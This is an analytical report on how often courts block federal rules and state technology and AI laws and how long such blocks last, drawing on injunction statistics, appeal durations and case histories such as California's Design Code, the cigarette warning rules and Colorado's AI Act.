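No dataset covers requests for interim relief against all federal rules. To count requests for nationwide injunctions, Clopton and colleagues searched a database of federal decisions for "nationwide injunction" and "national injunction" and found 667 cases. Research assistants then read each case and recorded whether someone had asked for such an injunction against a federal rule or similar action, and whether the court had granted it.

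Courts granted 40 to 45 percent of the requests under the presidents before Trump and about 56 percent during his first term. The study reports how many injunctions district judges issued (4 under George W. Bush, 12 under Barack Obama and 64 under Trump) but not how many were requested. At a grant rate of around 40 percent, the four injunctions under Bush would have come from only about ten requests, so one more or one fewer injunction would have changed the rate by about ten percentage points.

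These rates only roughly indicate how often rules are blocked early, because they combine preliminary and permanent injunctions. The search did not systematically capture stays, so a switch by judges from stays to injunctions could look like an increase in blocking. It also missed injunctions in cases that used neither search phrase, and few judges used those phrases before the 2010s. The rates also predate *CASA*, which has ended most injunctions of this kind.

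Stays of EPA rules in the D.C. Circuit are much rarer. Bloomberg Law's *D.C. Circuit's Opaque Approach on EPA Rules Perplexes Litigants* (2024) identified 18 requests between January 2016 and October 2024, of which the court granted 4 (22 percent). The three Baker Botts lawyers who wrote the article consider the court stingy with stays, so they had no reason to understate its refusals. The court gave specific reasons in only 4 of the 18 orders, which left the lawyers little basis for explaining the refusals.

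Other courts have been more willing than the D.C. Circuit to halt rules. When EPA rejected 23 states' plans for reducing ozone pollution, seven appeals courts outside Washington put its rejections on hold. The D.C. Circuit refused to halt the federal plan that replaced the states' plans, but the Supreme Court then halted it in *Ohio v. EPA*.

Challengers seem to consider the difference between courts when choosing where to file. Dimenstein and colleagues found that over half of the challenges to Clinton's major rules began in the D.C. Circuit, compared with 12 percent of those to Trump's. Almost 40 percent of the challenges to Biden's major rules began in the Fifth Circuit or one of its trial courts. For a rule that companies can challenge anywhere in the country, 22 percent probably underestimates the risk of a stay.

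### How many litigated rules finally fall

To measure final outcomes, Clopton and colleagues ran a separate search for cases from 2012 to 2022 in which someone asked a court to vacate an agency rule under the APA. The search returned 1,486 cases, and they read a random sample of about 450, of which 204 were challenges of this kind. Courts vacated the rule in about 58 percent of the 204, or roughly 118 cases. The rate was around half under Obama and Biden and closer to 70 percent under Trump.

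That is fairly close to the 51 percent of major rules in the other study that lost at least in part, but the two figures measure different things. The major-rules study counts each rule once, however many courts ruled on it, and includes partial losses. The vacatur search also covers minor rules, but it misses decisions that do not cite section 706 and some that call the rule an "order".

EPA's record shows that an early ruling is a poor guide to the final one. The agency lost about twice as many cases as it won in the vacatur sample, even though the D.C. Circuit refused most requests to stay its rules. Some of the rules that courts eventually struck down must therefore have been in force for much of the litigation. According to Bloomberg Law, this is unfair to companies, which may spend heavily to comply with a rule that later proves invalid. But the public also got some protection from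 air pollution while those rules were in force.

### Why agencies seem to lose about half the time

A 50 percent loss rate does not necessarily mean that half of all rules are unlawful. The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in 1984. When both sides can predict who would win, they usually settle or never start a lawsuit, because litigation is expensive. Judges therefore mostly decide cases where the two sides disagree about the likely result, and in close cases each side wins about half the time.

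An invented example shows how little the win rate can reveal. Suppose a careful agency and a careless one each issue 100 rules.

| | Careful agency | Careless agency |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful rules, which nobody challenges | 70 | 30 |
| Clearly unlawful rules, which the agency withdraws under threat of a suit | 10 | 50 |
| Close cases, which a court decides | 20 | 20 |
| Close cases that the challenger wins | 10 | 10 |
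| Challengers' win rate in court | 50% | 50% |
| Unlawful rules in total | 20 | 60 |

The careless agency issues three times as many unlawful rules as the other, but a researcher who reads only court decisions would see no difference between them. The researcher would also miss most of the rules that litigation stops, because the careless agency withdraws 50 rules and loses only 10 in court.

The win rate moves away from half when one side cares more about the result or predicts it better. A trade association that plans to bring similar suits in a dozen states has a reason to start with its strongest cases, because a loss would set a bad precedent for the rest. That should push its win rate above half. A government that keeps defending weak rules will also lose more often. The Trump administration's high loss rates could therefore mean that its rules were weaker, that it was less willing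 to back down, or that challengers chose their cases better. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Clopton and colleagues add that a higher grant rate may be temporary, since both sides will adjust once they learn how judges are ruling.

The argument applies less well to state statutes. An agency can withdraw a rule it expects a court to strike down, but an attorney general cannot repeal a statute. Clearly invalid statutes are therefore more likely to reach a judge than clearly invalid agency rules, and challengers should win more than half of their cases against state statutes even without choosing those cases carefully.

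### Emergency rules

If a frightening AI incident led the federal government to regulate in a hurry, the nearest precedent would be the emergency temporary standards of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA may issue such a standard without the usual public comment if workers face a "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard can take effect immediately, and OSHA is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months.

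OSHA's emergency temporary standards have done badly in court. According to a November 2021 Fifth Circuit opinion, summarized by JD Supra, OSHA had issued 10 in its history. Challengers sued over 6, and only 1 of those survived.

The Fifth Circuit case concerned a standard that required employers with at least 100 workers to have them vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The court suspended the standard one day after it took effect. Another appeals court later let it go ahead, but the Supreme Court halted it on 13 January 2022, holding that OSHA probably lacked the authority to issue it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard*, 2022). This case brings OSHA's record to 6 losses in 7 challenges.

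An older case that OSHA lost is closer to the problem an emergency AI rule would face. In 1983 OSHA cut the permitted exposure to asbestos by three-quarters and estimated that six months under the new limit would save about 80 lives. The Fifth Circuit blocked the standard in *Asbestos Information Association v. OSHA* (1984). It accepted that 80 deaths could be a grave danger but distrusted the estimate, which came from a mathematical extrapolation that outsiders had not had a chance to criticize. An agency acting against a new AI risk would have a harder time, because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of medical data on asbestos.

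Seven cases over fifty years are too few for a reliable rate, and all of them arose under one unusually strict statute. An AI agency with a less strict statute might do better in court. But Congress has not created a similar emergency power for AI, so an agency in a hurry would have to invoke the APA's "good cause" exception to public comment, which courts read narrowly. It would also need to find its authority over AI in an older law.

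### A tally for state technology laws

Nobody publishes systematic statistics on how often judges block state statutes. But law firms track suits against state technology laws closely enough that one can build a tally, because NetChoice brings most of them.

The table below covers state laws on minors' use of social media, on the design of services that children use, and on app stores. It includes a law only if NetChoice or a similar group, such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked for a preliminary injunction and a trial judge ruled on the request by the end of June 2026. It counts two companion Utah laws as one. The main sources are Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *Children’s Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026). Details of the Nebraska ruling come from MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026),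 and those of several later appeals come from NetChoice's *Litigation Center*.

| Laws | Number | Did the trial judge block the law? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas (three laws), Colorado, Georgia, Utah, Virginia | 7 | Yes | Blocked at least in part; appeals pending in July 2026 |
| Ohio | 1 | Yes | Still blocked; an appeals court ruled for the state in June 2026 but put its own ruling on hold |
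| California (design code) | 1 | Yes | Partly blocked, after an appeals court narrowed the injunction |
| California (addictive feeds), Nebraska, Texas (HB 18) | 3 | In part | Partly blocked |
| Florida, Mississippi, Texas (app stores) | 3 | Yes | In force, after appeals courts suspended the injunctions |
| Tennessee | 1 | No | No injunction known, but an appeals court has thrown out the refusal |

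Trial judges blocked 15 of the 16 laws at least in part, or 94 percent. Adding the three failed requests by Meta, TikTok and Google over California's addictive feeds law lowers the rate to 15 successes out of 19, or 79 percent. An earlier count in LexisNexis' *NetChoice’s Leadership of Tech’s Legal Fights with States* found temporary injunctions in 9 of NetChoice's 10 suits, the latest against Utah's law in September 2024.

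The tally leaves out suits in which no judge had ruled on interim relief. NetChoice won a final judgment against Louisiana's social media law without an interim ruling. It sued over South Carolina's design code four days after the code took effect in February 2026, but no judge had blocked the code by June.

States have done better on appeal. Of the 15 laws that trial judges blocked, 3 are back in force in full, and California can again enforce more of its design code. Loeb & Loeb note that NetChoice, after a long run of success, has started to lose some of these cases. Part of the reason is that courts disagree about how the First Amendment applies, as the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) describes. Trial judges in Utah and Virginia held that a law aimed at sites for social interaction regulates speech by its content and must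 pass strict scrutiny. The Eleventh Circuit found a similar definition in Florida's law content-neutral, so that law only has to pass intermediate scrutiny, which is easier. In October 2026 the court held that it does. The injunction against Georgia's law may not last, because Georgia is in the same circuit.

Laws on minors' use of social media are also challenged often. Mayer Brown counted 21 states with such laws by July 2026, and its list of lawsuits covers laws in 13 of them, or 62 percent. Some of the laws in the other eight states had not yet taken effect, so the figure may rise.

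A legislator drafting an AI safety law should not expect a 94 percent chance of an injunction. Most of the laws behind that figure restrict who may read or post online, which makes them especially exposed to speech claims. NetChoice also chooses which laws to challenge, and with dozens of active cases, it knows which arguments work in which courts. NetChoice (2025) reports that it filed 10 new cases that year and won four permanent injunctions. Its record is a reasonable guide for an age limit on chatbots, but much less so for a requirement to secure a model's weights.

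### A tally for AI laws

The tally for AI laws contains only four state laws on which a trial judge has ruled on a request for a preliminary injunction. The dates for the two California laws come from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* and AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, and the date for Minnesota's nudification ban comes from AI Challenge Watch.

| Law | Trial judge's ruling | Main reason | What happened next |
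|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (election deepfakes) | Blocked nearly all of it, 2 Oct 2024 | Challenger likely to win | State did not appeal the injunction; judge struck the law down in Aug 2025 |
| Minnesota's election deepfake law | Refused, Jan 2025 | Delay, and one challenger's lack of standing | Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal, Feb 2026 |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Refused, 4 March 2026 | Challenger not shown likely to win | Appeal pending |
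| Minnesota HF 1606 (nudification) | Refused, 4 Sept 2026 | Delay and no irreparable harm | Eighth Circuit halted the law during the appeal, 2 Oct 2026 |

Trial judges granted one of the four requests, but two of the four laws are now out of force, or three of five if one includes Colorado's SB 24-205, where both sides agreed to a stay. Challengers have won both cases that reached final judgment, against AB 2839 and its companion law on platforms, AB 2655. The count may miss suits against narrower state laws, such as those on deepfakes or automated pricing.

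The four rulings are not a random sample. Christopher Kohls was a challenger in two of the cases and xAI was the challenger in the other two, so the tally partly reflects how these two litigate. Even if the sample were random, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the grant rate would run from about 1 percent to 81 percent.

AI laws are not necessarily stronger legally than social media laws. Minnesota won twice in trial court largely because the challengers had waited too long, a problem NetChoice could have avoided by suing sooner. Only the two California judges assessed whether the challenger was likely to win, and they reached opposite conclusions. For a state that expects a well-prepared opponent, those two rulings are a better guide than the overall 25 percent figure.

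There are no systematic data on how often AI laws face legal challenges. Calculating a rate would require a count of all the AI laws that states have enacted, and that count would depend heavily on whether a one-line amendment about deepfakes qualifies as an AI law. No one has yet requested an injunction against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

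## How long a blocked rule stays blocked

A preliminary injunction lasts until a court lifts it or the case ends, and nobody can predict when that will be. Official statistics on court delay are only a starting point, because they describe typical cases and few suits against major new rules are typical.

### How long courts take

In the year to 30 June 2026, the median civil case in a federal trial court took 6.9 months from filing to disposition, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. For cases that went to trial, the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months. A suit against a regulation usually takes longer than the first figure, which includes many cases that settle or fail early; about 30 percent of the year's civil filings were prisoner petitions. It usually takes less time than the second, because trials settle disputes about facts, and a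 judge can often decide whether a law is valid from written arguments alone.

The 6.9-month median can also change sharply from one year to the next, as it was 22.5 months a year earlier. It counts only cases that ended during the year, and the courts had just reduced their backlog of cases more than three years old from 261,163 to 124,112.

Once a trial judge has blocked a rule, the length of the appeal matters more. The median time from the notice of appeal to the court's decision varies nearly threefold across the country, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*.

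| Appeals court | Median, in months | Rules it would hear a case about |
|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit | 15.9 | New York's RAISE Act |
| Ninth Circuit | 11.5 | California's SB 53 and AB 2013 |
| Seventh Circuit | 11.5 | Illinois's SB 315 |
| D.C. Circuit | 10.9 | Many federal agency rules |
| Fifth Circuit | 8.1 | Texas laws, and federal rules that companies choose to challenge there |
| Eighth Circuit | 5.8 | Minnesota's nudification ban |

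Important appeals probably take longer than these medians suggest. In the year to September 2025, the national median was 10.2 months, but the courts decided nearly three-quarters of civil and criminal appeals without oral argument, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A*. Appeals over new statutes nearly always get an argument. The median time was 6.0 months to the last main brief, another 4.1 months to argument or submission, and then 2.9 months to a ruling in argued cases. Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, but these total about 13 months. Appeals that go directly from a federal agency to an appeals court took a median of 13.7 months, according to *Table B-4C*.

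If a judge blocked the RAISE Act on 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect, and New York appealed at once, the Second Circuit, at its median pace, would decide the appeal in late April 2028. Congress can shorten the process for a federal law by sending challenges straight to an appeals court, as it did in the 2024 TikTok statute.

### Two appeals over the Design Code

One appeal is often not enough to unblock a rule. California passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code, a children's online safety law, in September 2022, with an effective date of 1 July 2024, according to Kilpatrick's *Ninth Circuit Allows Key Provisions of the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*. No part of it took effect until April 2026. The dates of the rulings come from a timeline published by NetChoice, which challenged the law.

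| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| First injunction, and the state's appeal | 18 Sept 2023 to 16 Aug 2024 | 11 |
| Back in the trial court | 16 Aug 2024 to 13 March 2025 | 7 |
| Second injunction, and the state's second appeal | 13 March 2025 to 3 April 2026 | 13 |

Both appeals took about as long as the Ninth Circuit's median appeal. The block lasted so long because of the remand, an order that sends a case back to the lower court to redo something. The Supreme Court had decided *Moody* on the day the Design Code was due to take effect, so the Ninth Circuit left one group of duties blocked and sent the rest back for the analysis that *Moody* requires. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, points out that the state could in theory have enforced the rest during the remand but agreed to a pause.

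The trial judge then blocked the whole law again, this time reasoning that a law covering services "likely to be accessed by children" regulates speech by its content. Smith (2026), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, rejected this, finding that NetChoice had not assembled evidence of how the law applied to the full range of businesses it covers. He added that a party to so many of these cases presumably knew what courts expect. By then, the law had been out of force for another year.

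Marmor lists the duties that the March 2026 decision unblocked, which include setting children's privacy controls to the highest level by default and limiting location tracking. NetChoice had never challenged most of these duties individually, but they were out of force for 21 months because the injunctions covered the entire statute. The Ninth Circuit's mandate, the formal order returning the case to the trial court, put them into effect on 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). The duty to assess risks to children is still blocked, along with several limits on using their data.

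After a three-judge panel of an appeals court rules, the losing side can also ask all of the court's active judges to rehear the case. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit agreed to do this in a case over a Texas law that makes companies filter content for minors, three months after a panel had partly upheld a block on the law, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*.

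### Seventeen years of cigarette warnings

In 2009 Congress ordered the FDA to require cigarette packs to carry color pictures of the effects of smoking, but American packs still do not have them. Willett (2026) recounts most of the history in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*.

The FDA issued its first rule requiring picture warnings on cigarette packs in June 2011. Tobacco companies sued, and a trial judge blocked the rule that November. In August 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck it down because the FDA had not shown that the pictures would reduce smoking. The court had refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test because the rule did not correct a deception. Two years later, in a case about meat labels, the full D.C. Circuit overruled that limit on the test, but this did not revive the rule. The FDA proposed a new rule seven years after the first was struck down,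 and only after health groups sued and a judge set a deadline.

The second rule, issued in March 2020, was due to take effect on 18 June 2021. Companies sued in Texas, and the trial judge postponed the effective date several times, at first with the FDA's agreement. In December 2022 he ruled for the companies under the First Amendment, without deciding their claims about the FDA's procedure and its powers under the statute. The Fifth Circuit reversed him in March 2024 and sent the case back for a ruling on those claims.

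For much of 2024, no court order blocked the rule. But the statute gives companies 15 months to redesign their packs, and the FDA announced that it would generally not enforce the rule until 12 December 2025, according to a notice on JD Supra. In January 2025, eleven months before enforcement was due to begin, the judge postponed the rule again until final judgment, as the FDA's *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements* page records. His main reason was that Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA's rule required eleven.

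Willett upheld the postponement on 18 August 2026, 19 months after the judge ordered it. By then, a judge in Georgia had vacated the same rule in another company's suit because the FDA had not disclosed important data during the public comment period. The FDA now has to overcome two orders in different appeals courts, and the orders rest on unrelated grounds.

The courts are responsible for only part of this delay. If the first rule had taken effect on schedule in September 2012, the pictures would have been on packs for more than 14 years by now. About half of that time passed before the FDA proposed a replacement. Deciding the case one claim at a time added to the rest. If the judge had ruled on all the companies' claims in 2022, the Fifth Circuit could have settled in one appeal what has so far taken two.

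### Blocks that ended within months

Texas's app store law stayed blocked for five months. The law requires companies such as Apple and Google to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Judge Robert Pitman blocked it on 23 December 2025, nine days before it was due to take effect, and the state appealed within days.

Texas asked for a stay while its appeal was pending. A party normally has to ask the trial judge first, and Judge Pitman refused the request in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2026). The Fifth Circuit lifted the block on 28 May in a two-paragraph order that gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026).

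A week later, the Fifth Circuit replaced that order with an eleven-page one, *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The judges thought Pitman had probably been wrong to apply strict scrutiny, reasoning that downloading an app is a commercial transaction. They added that his injunction protected everyone, although after *CASA* it could protect at most the plaintiffs and the trade group's identified members.

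Cobler and Nguyen (2026), in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, report that on 6 July the justices declined to intervene, and that the Fifth Circuit had scheduled an expedited hearing for August. No later ruling was known by early December. If the challengers win the appeal, the law could be blocked again.

Florida's social media law followed a similar course. A trial judge blocked it on 3 June 2025, and the Eleventh Circuit suspended his order on 25 November, less than six months later. In both states the judges let the law apply during the appeal, while the Design Code remained blocked until each appeal was over. Winning a stay can therefore matter more to a state than a fast appeal.

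### When a new administration takes over the case

Whether a federal rule survives also depends on the government's willingness to defend it. The federal government stopped defending the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from existing power plants, before any court had decided whether the plan was lawful.

The EPA signed the plan in August 2015. The D.C. Circuit refused to halt it, but the Supreme Court did so on 9 February 2016, by five votes to four. *Halting Administrative Action in the Supreme Court* quotes, in a footnote, the Court's later description of its order as "preventing the rule from taking effect". The plan's effective date had in fact passed seven weeks before the order, but the first requirement, that states submit their own plans, was not due until September 2016.

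To move quickly, the D.C. Circuit skipped the usual three-judge panel and heard the case before all its available judges that September, but it had not ruled when President Trump took office in January 2017. The new EPA asked the court to pause the case while the agency reconsidered the plan, and the court agreed in April. The Supreme Court's stay lasted as long as the case did, so pausing the case also prolonged the stay. That year, Judge David Tatel objected that the stay and the pause together were relieving the EPA of its legal duty to regulate. The agency repealed the plan in June 2019, 40 months after the stay began.

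The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put even less effort into defending a rule before giving it up. In April 2024 it banned most non-compete clauses, contract terms that stop workers from joining a rival. It estimated that these clauses bound about 30 million people. The ban was due to take effect on 4 September. Ryan, a tax services firm in Dallas, sued within hours of the FTC's vote. In July Judge Ada Brown blocked the ban for Ryan and the business groups that had joined its suit, and on 20 August she set it aside for everyone. A judge in Pennsylvania had meanwhile concluded that the FTC probably had the power to issue the ban.

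The FTC appealed under President Biden but dropped the appeal in September 2025, under President Trump. The agency's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the ban as a commissioner. No appeals court resolved the disagreement between the two trial judges. Repealing a rule ordinarily requires a public comment period and a reasoned explanation that opponents can challenge in court, and the FTC avoided both by dropping the appeal.

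Democratic administrations have done the same. In March 2021 the Biden administration stopped defending a Trump rule that made it harder for immigrants who might use public benefits to get green cards, so a trial judge's order vacating the rule stood. Chief Justice John Roberts complained the next year, in *Arizona v. San Francisco*, that this had let the government get rid of a rule without public comment.

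Even a brief block can defeat a rule if it delays the deadline past a change of administration. The Corporate Transparency Act, enacted in 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned them, and existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to file. A Texas judge halted the requirement on 3 December 2024. After a series of conflicting orders, the last nationwide block ended on 18 February 2025. The Treasury set a new deadline of 21 March, then exempted all American companies on that day. Without the block, the original deadline would have passed 19 days before the administration changed.

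If a block lasts 24 months and starts at a random point in a four-year presidential term, it has a 50 percent chance of spanning an inauguration. The actual risk is probably higher, because agencies often finish their biggest rules late in a term. The EPA signed the Clean Power Plan 17 months before an inauguration, and the FTC approved its ban nine months before one. The presidency changed parties at the 2017, 2021 and 2025 inaugurations.

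State AI laws are safer in this respect, because only a legislature can repeal or rewrite a statute, as Colorado's did while enforcement was paused. But a new attorney general can stop defending a statute in court. When California's officials refused to defend the state's ban on same-sex marriage, the Supreme Court held in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013) that the private citizens who had sponsored the ban had no standing to appeal in the officials' place. Private supporters of an AI safety law would also lack standing to appeal if the state stopped defending it.

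### Months lost

The table shows the months lost, counted from the day a rule was due to take effect or the day a court blocked it, whichever came later. The count ends when officials could enforce the rule, when the government abandoned it, or on 5 December 2026 if neither has happened. For the first cigarette rule, the count ends instead when its replacement was due.

| Rule | Signed or issued | Due to take effect | Blocked | Unblocked or abandoned | Months lost |
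|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette warnings, first rule | June 2011 | 22 Sept 2012 | 7 Nov 2011 | Struck down Aug 2012; replacement due 18 June 2021 | 105 |
| Cigarette warnings, second rule | March 2020 | 18 June 2021 | From 2020, with a gap in 2024 | Still blocked | 65 so far |
| Clean Power Plan | Aug 2015 | 22 Dec 2015 | 9 Feb 2016 | Repealed 19 June 2019 | 40 |
| Design Code, parts still blocked | Sept 2022 | 1 July 2024 | 18 Sept 2023 | Still blocked | 29 so far |
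| Design Code, parts now in force | Sept 2022 | 1 July 2024 | 18 Sept 2023 | Unblocked 3 April 2026 | 21 |
| FTC ban on non-compete clauses | April 2024 | 4 Sept 2024 | 20 Aug 2024 | Appeal dropped 5 Sept 2025 | 12 |
| Florida social media law | March 2024 | 1 Jan 2025 | 3 June 2025 | Unblocked 25 Nov 2025 | 6 |
| Texas app store law | May 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 23 Dec 2025 | Unblocked 28 May 2026 | 5 |
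| Company ownership reports | Sept 2022 | 1 Jan 2025 | 3 Dec 2024 | Unblocked 18 Feb 2025; American companies exempted in March | 2 |

These rules were chosen because their court records are long or unusually clear, so they are not a random sample. Famous cases tend to be slow. Even listing every rule blocked today, famous or not, would overrepresent long blocks, because a 60-month block is 12 times as likely as a five-month block to be in place on any given day.

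An average of the last column would mean little, because the second cigarette rule and parts of the Design Code are still blocked and their totals can only grow. Leaving them out would be worse, since the blocks that have already ended are disproportionately the short ones. In the table, the four blocks that a court lifted delayed their rules by an average of 8.5 months, far less than the two still running already have.

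Statisticians call unfinished durations like these censored and have standard methods for handling them. Those methods do not solve the problem of abandoned rules, because the duration for an abandoned rule measures how long the government took to give up. The FTC's ban appears to have lost 12 months and the freed parts of the Design Code 21, but those parts are now law, and the FTC's ban never will be unless the agency starts again.

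A more useful figure is the share of rules in force at a fixed time after they were due. Suppose courts block ten rules on the day they should take effect. Four take effect after 3, 5, 8 and 12 months, the government abandons three in the second year, and three are still blocked at the end of that year. The average delay for the four that took effect is seven months, but only two of the ten are in force after six months and only four after two years. Nobody appears to publish this figure for federal rules or state technology laws.

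### Does an early injunction sway the final ruling?

In principle, a preliminary ruling should not affect the final one. The Supreme Court held in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that a judge's findings on a preliminary injunction do not bind the court at trial.

Some scholars doubt that judges can put an early opinion aside so easily. The law professor Kevin Lynch argued in *The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions* (2014) that a judge who has publicly predicted a winner may be reluctant to find otherwise later. He relied on psychological research into how people stick to earlier decisions. In one experiment of this kind, published by Barry Staw in 1976, business students chose which division of a company to fund. When that division then did badly, they gave it more money than students who had inherited someone else's choice did. This finding may not carry over fully to judges,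 who have to give reasons that a higher court can check.

It is hard to tell from court records alone whether early rulings lock in final ones, because the two should agree most of the time anyway. If judges block laws when they think the challenger has a 75 percent chance of winning, and their estimates are accurate, challengers will win 75 percent of those cases even without lock-in. A rate of 90 percent would suggest lock-in, but it could also mean that the judges' early estimates were too cautious. Judges almost never state a probability, so there is nothing to compare the final results with. Many blocked rules also never reach a final ruling, because the government repeals or rewrites them first.

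The cases above fit the lock-in theory but do not prove it. Judge Brown turned her early view of the FTC's ban into a final judgment in 48 days. The trial judges in the Design Code and cigarette cases each ruled for the challengers, were overturned at least in part, and then ruled for the challengers again on different grounds. A judge who was convinced that the law had several defects would have done the same. But the D.C. Circuit has refused to halt some EPA rules that courts later struck down, so refusing early relief does not seem to commit courts to upholding a rule.

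An injunction can also change the outcome by limiting the evidence and leaving time for circumstances to change. A law that has never applied produces no evidence of its compliance costs or benefits, so years later both sides are still arguing from predictions. By 2019 American power companies had cut their emissions by more than the Clean Power Plan would have required by 2030, mostly because gas and renewable energy had become cheap. This weakened both the companies' claim that the plan was impossible to meet and the case for reviving it.

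The Supreme Court ruled on the plan's legality in *West Virginia v. EPA*, more than six years after halting the plan, and held that the EPA had lacked the authority to issue it. The ruling was consistent with the stay, but only three of the five justices who had voted for the stay were still on the Court.

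## Delay that happens without a judge's ruling

In May 2024 Colorado enacted the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems, but no company ever had to comply with it. xAI sued over the law, but no judge decided whether it was lawful, or even whether xAI was likely to win. The legislature postponed the law, the attorney general agreed not to enforce it, and the legislature then replaced it with a weaker one.

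### Two years of second thoughts

Senate Bill 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. Developers and the businesses using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those businesses would also have had to run a risk-management program and assess each system's impact. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, despite what EPIC calls "reservations", and it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

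A month after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor published a letter promising to revise it. Legislators tried to do so in spring 2025 and failed. Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again. Legislators still could not agree on the substance, so they moved the effective date to 30 June 2026.

The next attempt, made before anyone had sued, came from a work group that Polis had set up. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the group's proposal of 17 March 2026 would have narrowed the law, given companies 90 days to correct a violation and moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the proposal also dropped bias audits and detailed mitigation plans.

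### An agreement in 18 days

xAI sued Weiser on 9 April, 82 days before the law was due to take effect. That was much earlier than in California or Minnesota, where it sued within a week of the effective date. It raised six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. Its equal protection claim concerned an exemption in the law for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado was allowing the kinds of discrimination it approved of and forbidding the rest.

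That claim also made it easy for the federal government to join the case. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the United States has an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that it is of general public importance. The Justice Department asked to join on 24 April, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day, according to the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* page. The department argued that companies could avoid liability only by adjusting their systems' outputs for different demographic groups, and that doing so would itself be discrimination. A challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act would probably not include an equal protection claim, so the department would need a judge's permission to join or would have to file its own suit.

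Also on 24 April, xAI and Weiser asked the court to suspend the case and enforcement of the law, and the Justice Department filed a second joint motion for the same purpose. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the second motion on 27 April. He explained in one sentence that a pause would save the parties money, use the court's time efficiently, not harm people outside the case and serve the public interest.

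His point about people outside the case is debatable. The law was meant to protect job applicants, tenants and borrowers, and nobody in the courtroom represented them. But the pause may have made little difference to them, because Weiser's office had already committed in the joint filing, according to Squire Patton Boggs, not to write rules or enforce the law until the legislative session and any resulting rulemaking were over.

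It made sense for Colorado to agree, since there is little point in defending a text that the legislature is about to change. A state also has a financial reason to replace a doubtful law quickly. If it loses a constitutional suit, it normally pays the challenger's legal fees, which xAI had requested. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), however, the Supreme Court held that a challenger cannot recover fees if it wins only a preliminary injunction and the state then repeals the law. There is no evidence that the chance to avoid fees influenced Weiser.

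### What the order allows

The order's two time limits run from events rather than calendar dates. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the law or its replacement. Weiser may not enforce either law for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

This protects companies more than a simple postponement would, because the state can never investigate or punish what they did during the pause. An ordinary preliminary injunction may not give them this protection. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), Justice John Paul Stevens argued that if a court lifts an injunction, the state may penalize violations committed while it was in force. The full Court has not decided the question.

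The order also seems to protect every company. The text on the docket bars Weiser from enforcing the law at all, and Bloomberg Government also read it that way, although Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes it as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. After *CASA*, xAI could hardly have won such a broad order on its own in a contested hearing. But parties can agree to more than a judge could have imposed, as the Supreme Court accepted for consent decrees in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986).

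Suppose Colorado adopts its final rules on 15 December 2026. xAI would then have until 12 January 2027 to file its motion. If the judge took 47 days to rule, as Judge Bernal did on xAI's motion in California, the ruling would come on 28 February and the protected period would end on 14 March. The replacement law would have been in effect for ten weeks, but the state could not punish anyone for breaking it during that time, even if xAI lost the motion. Each week of delay in the rulemaking could extend the protected period by another week. The order also sets no date for the pause to end by default, so if xAI never filed, Colorado would have to go back to court to end it.

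### The replacement law

When Chung signed the order, the legislature had two weeks left in its session and nobody had introduced a bill to revise the law. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original act, told Bloomberg Government that this was "par for the course". The legislature passed Senate Bill 26-189 in time, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

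The new law has none of the original's preventive duties, which would have made companies look for discrimination before it hurt anyone. It mostly helps people after a decision has gone against them. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for an association of privacy professionals, explains that a company must give notice that it uses an automated system for an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain in plain language what part the system played, and the person can correct wrong data about themselves, but not a score or a prediction.

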